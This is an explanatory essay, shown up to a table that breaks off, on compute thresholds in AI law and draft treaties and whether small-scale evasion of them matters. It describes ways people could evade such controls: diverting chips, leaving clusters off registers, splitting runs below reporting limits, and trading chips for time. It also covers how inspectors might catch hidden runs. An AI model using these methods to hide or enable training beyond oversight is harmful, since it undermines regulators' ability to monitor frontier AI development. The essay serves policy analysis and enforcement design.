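# Does small-scale evasion of a compute threshold matter when frontier AI training needs very large clusters?

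## Compute thresholds and what it means to evade one

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff measured in units of calculation. Above it, the developer of an AI model or the owner of a large group of computers faces a duty or a prohibition. The European Union, California and New York have all passed laws with such a cutoff, and several groups of researchers have drafted international agreements with stricter ones. Enforcers must decide how much effort to spend on small violations, such as a few smuggled processors or a rack of machines missing from a register. Whether a few dozen specialised processors in the wrong hands are harmless depends partly on what the rule counts and where it sets the cutoff, even though training the most capable models takes tens of thousands.

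### Why regulators count computation

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through training data. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Computing speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed.

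Regulators care about total training compute because it tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as developers increase compute, parameters and data together, a pattern described by scaling laws. Practical abilities also improve with compute, but sometimes abruptly. Early versions of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. The article therefore treats compute as a filter for picking out models that deserve closer scrutiny, and leaves the judgement of risk to that scrutiny.

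Testing capability directly would be better in principle, but a model can be tested only after it has been trained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its authors acknowledge that they would rather limit capability, but they limit compute because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do. A developer does know roughly how much compute a planned run will use, since it has to reserve the machines and the time.

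Compute thresholds also appeal to regulators because few companies can make the hardware. Large runs need AI accelerators, which are processors specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states might enforce AI treaties, TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the advanced logic, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. A regulator therefore has few factories to watch. The expense of the chips also means that the rules don't affect most people. Harned, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, reports an early estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $7–10 million and one of 10^26 FLOP ten times as much. Universities and small firms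 rarely spend that much on one model.

Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given ability requires, so a fixed threshold gradually becomes a worse measure of ability. Legislators have anticipated this. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure, and from 2027 California's Department of Technology must review the state's definition every year.

### From chips to FLOP

Accelerators are usually measured against Nvidia's H100, which can perform 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. One H100-equivalent is that much computing speed, whatever chips provide it.

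No real training run achieves the full speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. The share they do achieve is called utilisation. A reasonable working value is 40%; Scher and colleagues use 50% in their own calculations and call it realistic but optimistic. The training compute of a run is then a simple product:

number of chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time

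At 40% utilisation, a single H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP a day. It would reach 10^22 FLOP in under ten months and 10^26 FLOP in about 8,000 years. The rules below include thresholds at both 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP, so "evading a compute threshold" can describe very different undertakings.

A cluster is a group of accelerators connected so that they can work on one job. A legal definition has to be more precise, because an owner can spread chips over several rooms or link them by slower cables. The MIRI draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more computing speed or more memory than 16 H100s, if the chips are in the same place, exchange data between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on a task. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building qualify. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would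 exceed this threshold by accident.

### What the rules attach to

A *training threshold* applies to a model according to the compute used to train it, but there is no agreed standard for which compute to count. Published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general knowledge. Later training, such as fine-tuning on selected data or reinforcement learning (training by reward), is called post-training. The EU counts all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. California's Senate Bill 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), similarly counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a rule counted only pre-training, a developer could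 easily evade it by stopping that stage just below the threshold and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

Developers can train with shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster. The MIRI draft also requires developers to count either the 16-bit equivalent or the operations they performed, whichever is higher.

A *cluster threshold* applies to installed capacity, in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, regardless of what the owner does with it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed reporting duties on data centres with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s, roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents, and internal connections of 100 gigabits per second. Such rules supplement training thresholds because inspectors can find a data centre more easily than they can detect a training run.

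*Limits on who may buy chips* apply earlier, when the chips are sold. Under export controls, a government refuses to license the sale of advanced accelerators to certain countries or buyers, as the United States began to do with China in 2022. A seller who ignores such a control breaks the law even if the chips are never used for training. Three of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips.

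### Reporting duties and prohibitions

None of the three laws with a threshold in the table below forbids a training run. In the EU, a general-purpose model above 10^25 FLOP counts as posing a systemic risk, and its provider must meet additional requirements. The Commission can also classify a model based on other evidence, such as benchmark results, so a developer who stays just under the threshold may still have to meet those requirements.

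Under SB 53, any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report when it releases the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The legislators also found that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and may then need further legislation.

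New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act closely follows the Californian model. The bill that rewrote it, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same compute threshold and revenue line, and requires incident reports within 72 hours. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* confirms the 10^26 threshold for the law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, which also describes a comparable Illinois law, SB 315, with independent audits from the start of 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this emphasis on transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can track.

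The MIRI draft is much stricter. It aims to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, AI that is substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, and it bans every training run above 10^24 FLOP. Before starting a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer must submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The draft also bans post-training above 10^23 FLOP, and it counts any training of a model that predates the agreement as post-training.

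Much less evasion is tolerable under a ban than under a reporting requirement. A company that ignores SB 53 deprives California of a report about a model it was free to train anyway. Under a ban, a successful evader ends up with a model that the agreement exists to prevent, and Scher and colleagues hold that this must not happen even once.

### Thresholds in law and in proposals

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of eight proposals shows little agreement on the right threshold. Four of the proposals focus on verification methods and leave the threshold open. The four that give figures, all from 2025, are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's essay in *Keep the Future Human*. Aguirre wants hard caps on the compute for running models as well as for training them.

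| Rule | Status | Training compute (FLOP) | Installed capacity | Effect above the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | Law, in force | 10^25 | none | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |
| California SB 53 | Law, in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | none | Transparency and incident reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, effective 1 January 2027 | 10^26 | none | Transparency and incident reports |
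| US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in 2025 | 10^26 | 10^20 FLOP/s | Reports to the federal government |
| MIRI draft (Scher and colleagues) | Proposal | 10^24; 10^23 for post-training | none | Prohibition |
| | | 10^22 | 16 H100-equivalents | Approval of runs; declaration and monitoring of clusters |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Proposal | 10^25 | none | Prohibition |
| Miotti and colleagues | Proposal | 10^27 | 10^19 FLOP/s | Prohibition |
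| | | 10^25 | 10^17 FLOP/s | Licence |
| Aguirre | Proposal | 10^27 | 10^20 FLOP/s | Prohibition |
| | | 10^25 | 10^18 FLOP/s | Licence |

The proposed thresholds for banning training runs range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand, and those for licensing or monitoring range from 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP. Supervision of clusters would begin at 16 H100-equivalents in the MIRI draft, about 100 in Miotti and colleagues' proposal, and about 1,000 in Aguirre's.

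A ban at 10^27 FLOP is aimed at frontier runs, meaning training runs about as large as the largest being done at the time. The MIRI ban deliberately starts far lower. The draft would allow only a third of the roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP that the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used for its V3 model. Someone could break the MIRI limit without a frontier cluster, so the enormous number of chips that frontier training requires is less of a safeguard against evasion there than under a ban at 10^27.

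### Forms of small-scale evasion

Small-scale evasion means cheating with far fewer chips than a frontier training run uses. Evasion that is small by this measure can still exceed a legal limit. For example, an undeclared room with 32 H100s would hold twice what the MIRI draft permits outside monitored facilities, but it would have about one three-thousandth of the capacity at which Biden's order required a report.

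The method of evasion depends on what the rule covers. Sellers and buyers can evade limits on sales through diversion, which means moving chips to a buyer or country that the rules exclude. For example, a reseller might order servers for a permitted customer and send them on to a forbidden one, who may then use them openly at home. An owner can evade a register of clusters by leaving some chips off it, even if every purchase was legal. The undeclared stock may include machines bought years before the register existed. The MIRI draft forbids owners from splitting up or hiding a cluster to avoid declaring it, and from rotating small stockpiles among sites to defeat monitoring.

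The operator of a registered data centre can carry out an undeclared run without hidden hardware, either by misdescribing the job to inspectors or by dividing it into parts that each stay below the reporting threshold, a practice known as compute structuring. Offences can also be combined, as when diverted chips go into an undeclared cluster that then hosts an undeclared run. But an authority that has found only diverted chips does not yet know whether anyone has trained a forbidden model.

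Many small acts of evasion can also add up to a large total. A customs officer who intercepts 50 accelerators doesn't know how many other consignments got through. For this reason, Scher and colleagues insist that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, and that their share of the world's stock can be misleading, since it may shrink as legal production grows even if the number of hidden chips stays the same. Two hundred consignments of 50 make 10,000 accelerators. If they were H100s and one buyer gathered them all, they would form a cluster of about 10^19 FLOP/s, the capacity at which Miotti and colleagues would impose an outright ban.

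## The argument that small-scale evasion can be ignored

One common argument for ignoring small violations is that training a leading model takes a building full of chips, so an authority need only watch for such buildings. No single author makes the whole argument, but researchers, US officials and Nvidia have each used parts of it, though not always the same parts.

### Five premises

1. The capabilities that the rule targets come only from frontier runs.
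2. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of accelerators.
3. Those accelerators must sit together, on one fast network.
4. Small leaks do not add up to that number.
5. Someone would notice a leak large enough to matter.

If all five hold, an evader needs one very large cluster, cannot assemble it from small batches of chips, and cannot get it any other way without attracting attention. The authority can then concentrate on large purchases and large buildings, and tolerate some small-scale smuggling to keep the system cheap.

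The argument is also a bet about an inequality. To train a model with a given capability, an evader must satisfy

hidden chips × speed per chip × utilisation × time ≥ compute that the capability requires

Anyone who ignores small leaks is betting that the left side will stay well below the right. Each counterargument changes one of the terms.

| Premise | Counterargument | Effect on the inequality |
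|---|---|---|
| 1. Only frontier runs give the targeted capabilities | A developer can retrain an existing model, or aim for one narrow skill | Less compute required |
| 2. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips | Better algorithms do the same with less compute; a patient evader can run fewer chips for longer | Less compute required, or more time |
| 3. The chips must sit together | Separate groups of chips can train one model while exchanging results only rarely | Scattered chips count towards the total, at some cost in utilisation |
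| 4. Small leaks do not add up | Smuggled consignments and undeclared stock accumulate | More hidden chips |
| 5. Someone would notice a large leak | Sellers and governments lose track of chips after the sale | More time before discovery |

The argument depends on some premises more than others. If premise 1 fails for some dangerous capability, the argument fails for that capability, whatever is true of the chips. If premise 3 fails, the main effect is that the argument depends more on premise 4, because chips in many separate rooms could then contribute to one training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats this as likely, and recommends tracking chips instead of data centres partly for that reason. If premise 4 fails because small leaks accumulate, a defender of the argument can still rely on premise 5 and hold that the authorities would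 discover the accumulated chips before anyone used them.

### Monitoring designed for large runs

The most careful version of the argument comes from Shavit (2023). *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* suggested that AI chips should occasionally log what they are training, so that inspectors could check a sample of the chips for traces of a forbidden run. The proposal left out small-scale training. Nobody would monitor work on consumer graphics cards, and individuals who buy data-centre chips could be exempt as long as they own only a small fraction of them.

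Shavit exempted small users even though he acknowledged that small models, or large existing models after fine-tuning, could do substantial harm, for example by providing computer vision for terrorists' drones. He did so partly because policing small users would mean watching people's personal computers, which he considered unacceptable. He also doubted that governments could do it. Owners already held hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2023, many without the security features that his system required, and governments might be unable even to find them. Because of these chips and consumer hardware, the system could not reliably detect training runs below a certain size. That is a good reason to concentrate on larger runs, but not to assume that smaller ones are safe.

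His case for concentrating on large runs depends on premise 1, and he reported "intense disagreement" among researchers about it. In its favour, many recent breakthroughs had come from larger models and more data, and AI companies were still investing as if the best models would need ever more compute. But developers could often achieve a single narrow capability with a much smaller budget. So premise 1 is more plausible for a rule about general ability than for one about a single dangerous skill.

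Shavit doesn't need premise 3, since his system would also cover a run split among several data centres if each uses high-end chips. He also expected better chips and algorithms to reduce the number of chips needed for a given capability. He therefore proposed gradually extending enforcement to smaller quantities of chips, which makes the exemption for small-scale training provisional.

### How many smuggled chips are too many

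Analysts of US export controls have addressed the same question by asking how much chip smuggling to China the United States can tolerate. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends limiting smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year. This recommendation relies on premise 2. A laboratory needed thousands or even tens of thousands of chips to develop a frontier model, and China would need enough for several laboratories to keep pace with the United States. It concedes that a laboratory could in theory use fewer or older chips, but that this would cost more and take longer.

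They designed their enforcement proposals accordingly. Random inspections would only have to establish whether large-scale smuggling was happening, which their worked example defines as 10,000 chips or more. Purchases of eight chips or fewer, about one ordinary server, might be exempt so long as they remain a small part of the market. That condition matters because buyers could divide a large order into small ones to qualify for the exemption. They note that an existing US rule on low-value shipments forbids buyers to split orders, but that smugglers could ignore it.

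The CNAS paper does not accept premise 4 either. It estimates that a determined Chinese effort could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year under the enforcement at the time, and gives "tens or hundreds" as the goal for a better-funded enforcement system.

Grunewald and Aird (2023) used a much higher benchmark in *AI chip smuggling into China*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). They thought smuggling would partly void the US controls if it exceeded 25,000 chips a year from Nvidia's two latest generations, then the A100 and H100. They said they chose the figure "somewhat arbitrarily". It matched one estimate of the number of A100s OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and they thought such a supply could sustain at least one Chinese laboratory for about five years.

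This benchmark measures damage to an export policy, and leaks below it can still be harmful. A leak of 24,000 H100s falls below it, but at 40% utilisation those chips would pass 10^26 FLOP, the highest threshold in the Californian, New York and EU laws, in about four months.

Grunewald and Aird also estimated a probability for premise 5. They saw perhaps a 70% chance that the responsible US agency would suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of the total passing 25,000 chips, if smugglers moved more than that number in a year and the government took no new countermeasures. Even then, the agency might begin by investigating how large the problem was, and a buyer could complete the four-month run in the meantime. They also named an exception to premise 1, since rogue states or terrorist groups might need relatively few chips to fine-tune a model they had bought or stolen.

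### The exemption for small orders in the 2025 diffusion rule

The US government put a version of the argument into regulation in January 2025. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency Grunewald and Aird had in mind, issued a rule on the worldwide diffusion of AI technology that capped the number of advanced chips most countries could import. An exception called Low Processing Performance allowed small orders without an individual licence. According to *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75*, a US Census Bureau notice to exporters, the exception covered quantities "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models".

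The limit was 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per end user per calendar year. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was roughly 1,700 H100s. Perkins Coie's *bis publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*, a law firm's summary, equates the national quota of 790 million TPP with about 50,000 high-end chips, which is almost the same TPP per chip.

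A "small" order could therefore be worth more than $50 million at 2025 prices. In a year at 40% utilisation, 1,700 H100s would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is well below 10^26, as BIS intended, but it is twice the EU's threshold and about twenty times the level at which the MIRI draft would ban a run. The allowance also renewed every January, so a buyer could have added to the cluster each year.

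BIS took precautions against pooling. The exception did not apply to sales through distributors or to transfers within a country, and it was unavailable for destinations such as China and Russia. Buyers also had to notify the agency when they reached their annual limit. But there was little time to see whether these precautions would work, because the Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the whole diffusion rule, two days before BIS had planned to start applying the new restrictions to shipments.

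### Nvidia's argument from proportion

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips in question, has argued that smuggling is too small a share of the market to matter. In 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 Nvidia B300 chips, which US controls bar from China, in the network of the state-owned company China Telecom. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* quotes the response of an Nvidia spokesperson, who said that governments, researchers and journalists had found insignificant diversion, less than half of one percent in recent court cases. The spokesperson called this "a drop in the bucket" beside the computing power China already had, and described smuggling as "a nonfactor".

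The spokesperson did not say what the half of one percent was a share of, but mentioned tens of millions of Nvidia chips in service in approved countries. Half of one percent of 20 million chips is 100,000, four times Grunewald and Aird's benchmark, so even a very small share of such a large total can be enough for a frontier cluster.

Nvidia has also given practical reasons for discounting smuggled chips. Ta Nea's *FT* (2025), a Greek newspaper's account of a Financial Times investigation, reports the company's view that data centres built with such chips do not work in the long term, because they lack official support and servicing. Poor maintenance would reduce utilisation and time in the inequality. This matters less for a training run, which may last only a few months, than for a business that wants to run servers for years. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed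 to have* recounts that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had insisted that AI servers were too big to smuggle. In August 2026 the Taiwanese authorities charged several people with smuggling 74 AI servers into China, allegedly using forklifts and shipping containers.

Huang had changed his position by 3 December 2026, when he testified before the US Senate Banking Committee. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that he acknowledged smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, in which the chips came from "our customers' customers' customer".

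His explanation undermines premise 5. If the manufacturer cannot track its chips past the first few sales, a large leak may go unnoticed for a long time. In one alleged case, a Bangkok company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers, which then went to China. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, reports that officials think Nvidia should have noticed that the buyer lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space needed to run them. Nvidia disputes this and calls a startup's plan to grow in a friendly country an opportunity for America. The officials also believe that China has already received more than 115,000 restricted chips. Investigators did eventually notice, but premise 5 helps little unless they notice before the buyer has finished training.

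### Diminishing returns to compute

The best argument for tolerating small violations comes from scaling laws. Shavit notes that research on these laws suggests a model's prediction error, or loss, falls logarithmically at best as compute grows. If the relationship is logarithmic, every doubling of compute reduces the loss by the same amount, however large the run already is. Going from 10^25 to 2 × 10^25 FLOP would then reduce the loss as much as going from 10^24 to 2 × 10^24, but would take ten times as much additional compute. Shavit therefore expects that missing a violation of less than twofold may have limited consequences.

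Shavit's calculations cover only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because inspectors are unlikely to catch a run that ends immediately after passing it. They need a record made after the run passed the limit, since an earlier one doesn't prove a violation when the developer could have stopped there. A regulator who considers this twofold allowance too lenient can set the limit used for inspections at half the amount of compute that is of concern.

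On a logarithmic scale, doubling compute covers about 30% of the distance of a tenfold increase. A developer who secretly trains with 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP despite a limit of 10^24 therefore gains a little over a quarter of the improvement in loss that a run of 10^25 would have brought. This is a convincing defence for a company that modestly exceeds its permitted compute, but loss is an imperfect guide to ability. Some abilities, such as GPT-3's arithmetic, improve abruptly, and a legal limit might lie just below such a jump.

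The defence gives much weaker support for ignoring small clusters. If doubling the compute makes a model only slightly better, halving it makes the model only slightly worse. An evader with half the compute of a frontier run is only one doubling behind, and an evader with a tenth of it is a little more than three behind. So the more steeply returns diminish, the harder it is to argue that only frontier runs produce the capabilities the rule targets.

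### Relative and absolute standards

Some of the disagreement about small leaks comes from disagreement about the rule's purpose, which may be to preserve a lead over a rival. CNAS assumed this purpose when it asked how many chips China would need to keep pace with the United States. Senator Tim Scott, who chaired the December hearing, likewise spoke of a race that someone will win (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If the purpose is to stay ahead, a leak's importance depends on its share of the competitors' total compute, and a few hundred extra chips will not change who is ahead. Scott nevertheless wanted the door to China "slammed shut", which is stricter than the idea of a race alone would justify.

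For judging a race, it is more useful to compare the leaked chips with the clusters that rival laboratories train on than with all of Nvidia's chips in approved countries. Nvidia makes the second comparison, which includes a great many chips that no frontier laboratory uses. A leak of 100,000 chips could be a tiny part of the world's stock and still transform the prospects of the laboratory that received them.

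The purpose may instead be to ensure that nobody builds a certain capability at all. Under this standard, a leak matters according to its absolute size. Scher and colleagues adopt the standard in the MIRI draft, which is why they stress the absolute number of unmonitored chips. In their view, anyone who builds superintelligence anywhere threatens everyone, so a large lead for law-abiding developers gives no protection. Shavit adds that even a single success is worrying because, once a forbidden model exists, people can copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware.

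The same leak can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose one buyer obtains 500 H100s over a year and installs them in a single undeclared cluster. The chips would cost about $16 million at 2025 prices, and their number is within the "hundreds" that CNAS would accept. If the leading developer trains on 100,000 H100s, the buyer has 0.5% of the developer's computing speed. The leak has no real effect on the race, so it passes the relative test.

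At 40% utilisation, however, the 500 chips perform about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP a day. They would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 59 days, so the leak fails the absolute test. If the leading developer doubled its cluster to 200,000 chips, the buyer's share would fall by half, but the forbidden run would still take 59 days.

An absolute standard can tolerate some leaks if the limit is high enough. The same 500-chip cluster would need about 19 months to reach 10^25 FLOP, where Al Ramiah and colleagues would place their ban, and about 160 years to reach 10^27, the limit that Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues prefer. With a limit that high, an authority could safely ignore 500 chips that were never combined with others. Koopmanschap and Barten find no cluster size at which chip tracking stops working altogether, but obtaining enough chips outside an agreement becomes easier as the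 required number falls.

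## How many chips a training run needs, and for how long

Premise 2 is that a frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips. The number needed depends on how long the run lasts, because a developer with fewer chips can run them for longer. Many of the rules also apply to runs far smaller than the largest ones, and those runs may need far fewer chips.

### Trading chips for time

Training compute C is the product of the number of chips N, their peak speed s, their utilisation u and the time t. The number of chips that a run requires is therefore

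N = C / (s × u × t)

Chips and time are interchangeable here: a run that lasts twice as long needs half as many chips.

At 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year. A thousand of them would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the EU's threshold. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest publicly known one, would take roughly 160,000 H100s for 90 days or 40,000 for a year. Premise 2 is correct for a run of that size, even if the developer spreads it over a year.

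Utilisation is the least certain of the four terms. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models and hardware, had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed the growth of training compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training on one common chip, and much less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of the time generating attempts at a task. If utilisation were 20% instead of 40%, every chip count in this section would double.

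A training run needs fewer chips if they are faster. Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPU accelerators in the third quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts their combined speed at 2 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 per chip. About 16,000 of these TPUs could replace the 40,000 H100s in the year-long run.

### The minimum that an inspector should assume

Shavit made a similar calculation in 2023 and got lower numbers. He worked out how many H100s it would take to train each of several models in one year. OpenAI's GPT-3, DeepMind's Chinchilla and Google's PaLM already existed, and the others were projections of larger models built to Chinchilla's recipe.

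| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for one year, Shavit | H100s for one year at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 10 | 25 |
| Chinchilla | 5.8 × 10^23 | 19 | 46 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 82 | 205 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 314 | 790 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^26 | 4,030 | 10,200 |
| Chinchilla-10T (projected) | 1.3 × 10^28 | 412,000 | 1,040,000 |

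The figures differ by a factor of about 2.5 because Shavit assumes that developers can divide the work perfectly and use every chip at full speed. The assumption suits his purpose, which was to find how many chips inspectors would have to sample to catch a forbidden run, because a run on fewer chips is harder to catch. His column therefore gives the fewest chips an evader could use, and the last column is closer to what a competent developer would need.

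Shavit also found that using fewer chips for longer raises an evader's chance of escaping inspection by less than 5%, because inspectors would sample each chip more times during the longer run. But this result covers only chips that the inspectors know about. They cannot sample undeclared chips, so an evader who has them keeps the full advantage of a slow run.

### DeepSeek-V3 and its 2,048 chips

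The best-documented counterexample to premise 2 is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), DeepSeek's engineers report that they trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, while companies such as Google, Meta and xAI had clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. It has the same peak speed as an H100 but slower memory and slower links to other chips. According to the South China Morning Post, DeepSeek and its owner, the hedge fund High-Flyer, stockpiled H800s before the United States banned their export to China in 2023.

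The training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on 2,048 chips. The software developer Simon Willison compares this with the 30.84 million chip-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, eleven times as many. He also quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy as saying that this level of capability was supposed to require about 16,000 chips. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) rates the Llama model as comparable or worse, even though Meta trained it on H100s.

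A rough check supports DeepSeek's figures, which some observers doubt. Zhao and colleagues put the training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token (a word or piece of a word), and the model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, for a total of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. At their full 16-bit speed, the chips could have performed 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP in the reported time, so utilisation was about 37%. The same calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, which Epoch AI estimates at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, gives about 35%. DeepSeek supplied all the numbers for its own model, so the check cannot rule out a false account. But it shows that 2,048 chips were enough for the run DeepSeek described, and that 40% is a slightly generous working value for utilisation.

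DeepSeek needed so few chips partly because DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips process faster. At 40% utilisation, about 300 H100s could do the same amount of computation in a year. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the frontier in 2024, but it used less than a hundredth of the compute of the largest known training run from 2025.

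### The size of frontier runs

The strongest evidence for premise 2 is the growth of the largest runs. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, says that GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips in 2023 and that xAI built a cluster of about 100,000 in Memphis. It expects clusters of 300,000 to 500,000 to follow, and cites expert estimates that a single frontier model could require millions of chips by 2030. It therefore concludes that China can match current American clusters by combining smuggled, modified and domestic chips, but that this approach will fail once a frontier model requires millions.

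Chip counts from different years are hard to compare because newer chips are faster. Epoch AI estimates GPT-4's training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. OpenAI probably used A100s, which are about a third as fast as H100s. The same run would take about 6,800 H100s for 90 days, or 1,700 for a year. An evader who wants GPT-4's training compute today therefore needs far fewer than 25,000 chips, even without better algorithms.

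According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the largest known run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the largest data centres had about 300,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, one such site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about seven weeks.

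A leading company also has much more compute than any one run uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. Of the five developers it covers, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) had the fewest, about 615,000. These totals include the chips used to serve customers, which took up roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

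Much less is known about individual closed models. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP gives no figure for several of them, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For others, Epoch infers the compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch tried this method on models of known size, it was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method doesn't work for reasoning models, which also use extra compute while answering. This is a serious gap for 2026 because the leading models are now reasoning models.

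If the largest run had grown fivefold in the year after Grok 4, it would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP by mid-2026 and needed about 800,000 H100s for 90 days. But companies may have used their compute in other ways. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5, despite having more pre-training data than any other model. The largest run of 2026 could be several times the size of Grok 4's or hardly bigger.

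### Why developers avoid very long runs

If time can replace chips, a developer with 1,000 H100s could in principle repeat the Grok 4 run in 40 years. Nobody would do this, because better chips and methods would make the result obsolete long before the run finished. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this reasoning to derive a limit on how long a run is worth continuing.

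They imagine a developer who must finish a model by a fixed deadline D and has to choose a starting date S. A later start allows the developer to buy better hardware, use better algorithms and raise more money, but leaves less time for training. Suppose that these advantages together grow exponentially at a rate g, and that the developer fixes the hardware and method when the run begins. The effective compute by the deadline is then proportional to

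e^(gS) × (D − S)

Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives g × (D − S) = 1. The best length for the run, L = D − S, is therefore

L = 1 / g = 1 / (g_hardware + g_algorithms + g_spending)

Each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. For example, algorithms that become three times as efficient every year have a rate of ln 3, or about 1.10. If a run takes longer than L, the developer would have done better to start it later.

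With their 2022 estimates, Sevilla and colleagues get a limit of 6.5 months. Progress has been faster since. Epoch AI now uses growth rates of 1.35 times a year for hardware performance per dollar and 3 times a year for algorithms. A spending growth rate of 3.5 times a year is midway between the recent growth in total compute spending at OpenAI (3 times a year) and Anthropic (4 times). Together these rates give a limit of about 4.5 months.

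| Growth per year | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Sum of rates | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 estimates | 1.32× | 1.72× | 2.8× | 1.85 | 6.5 months |
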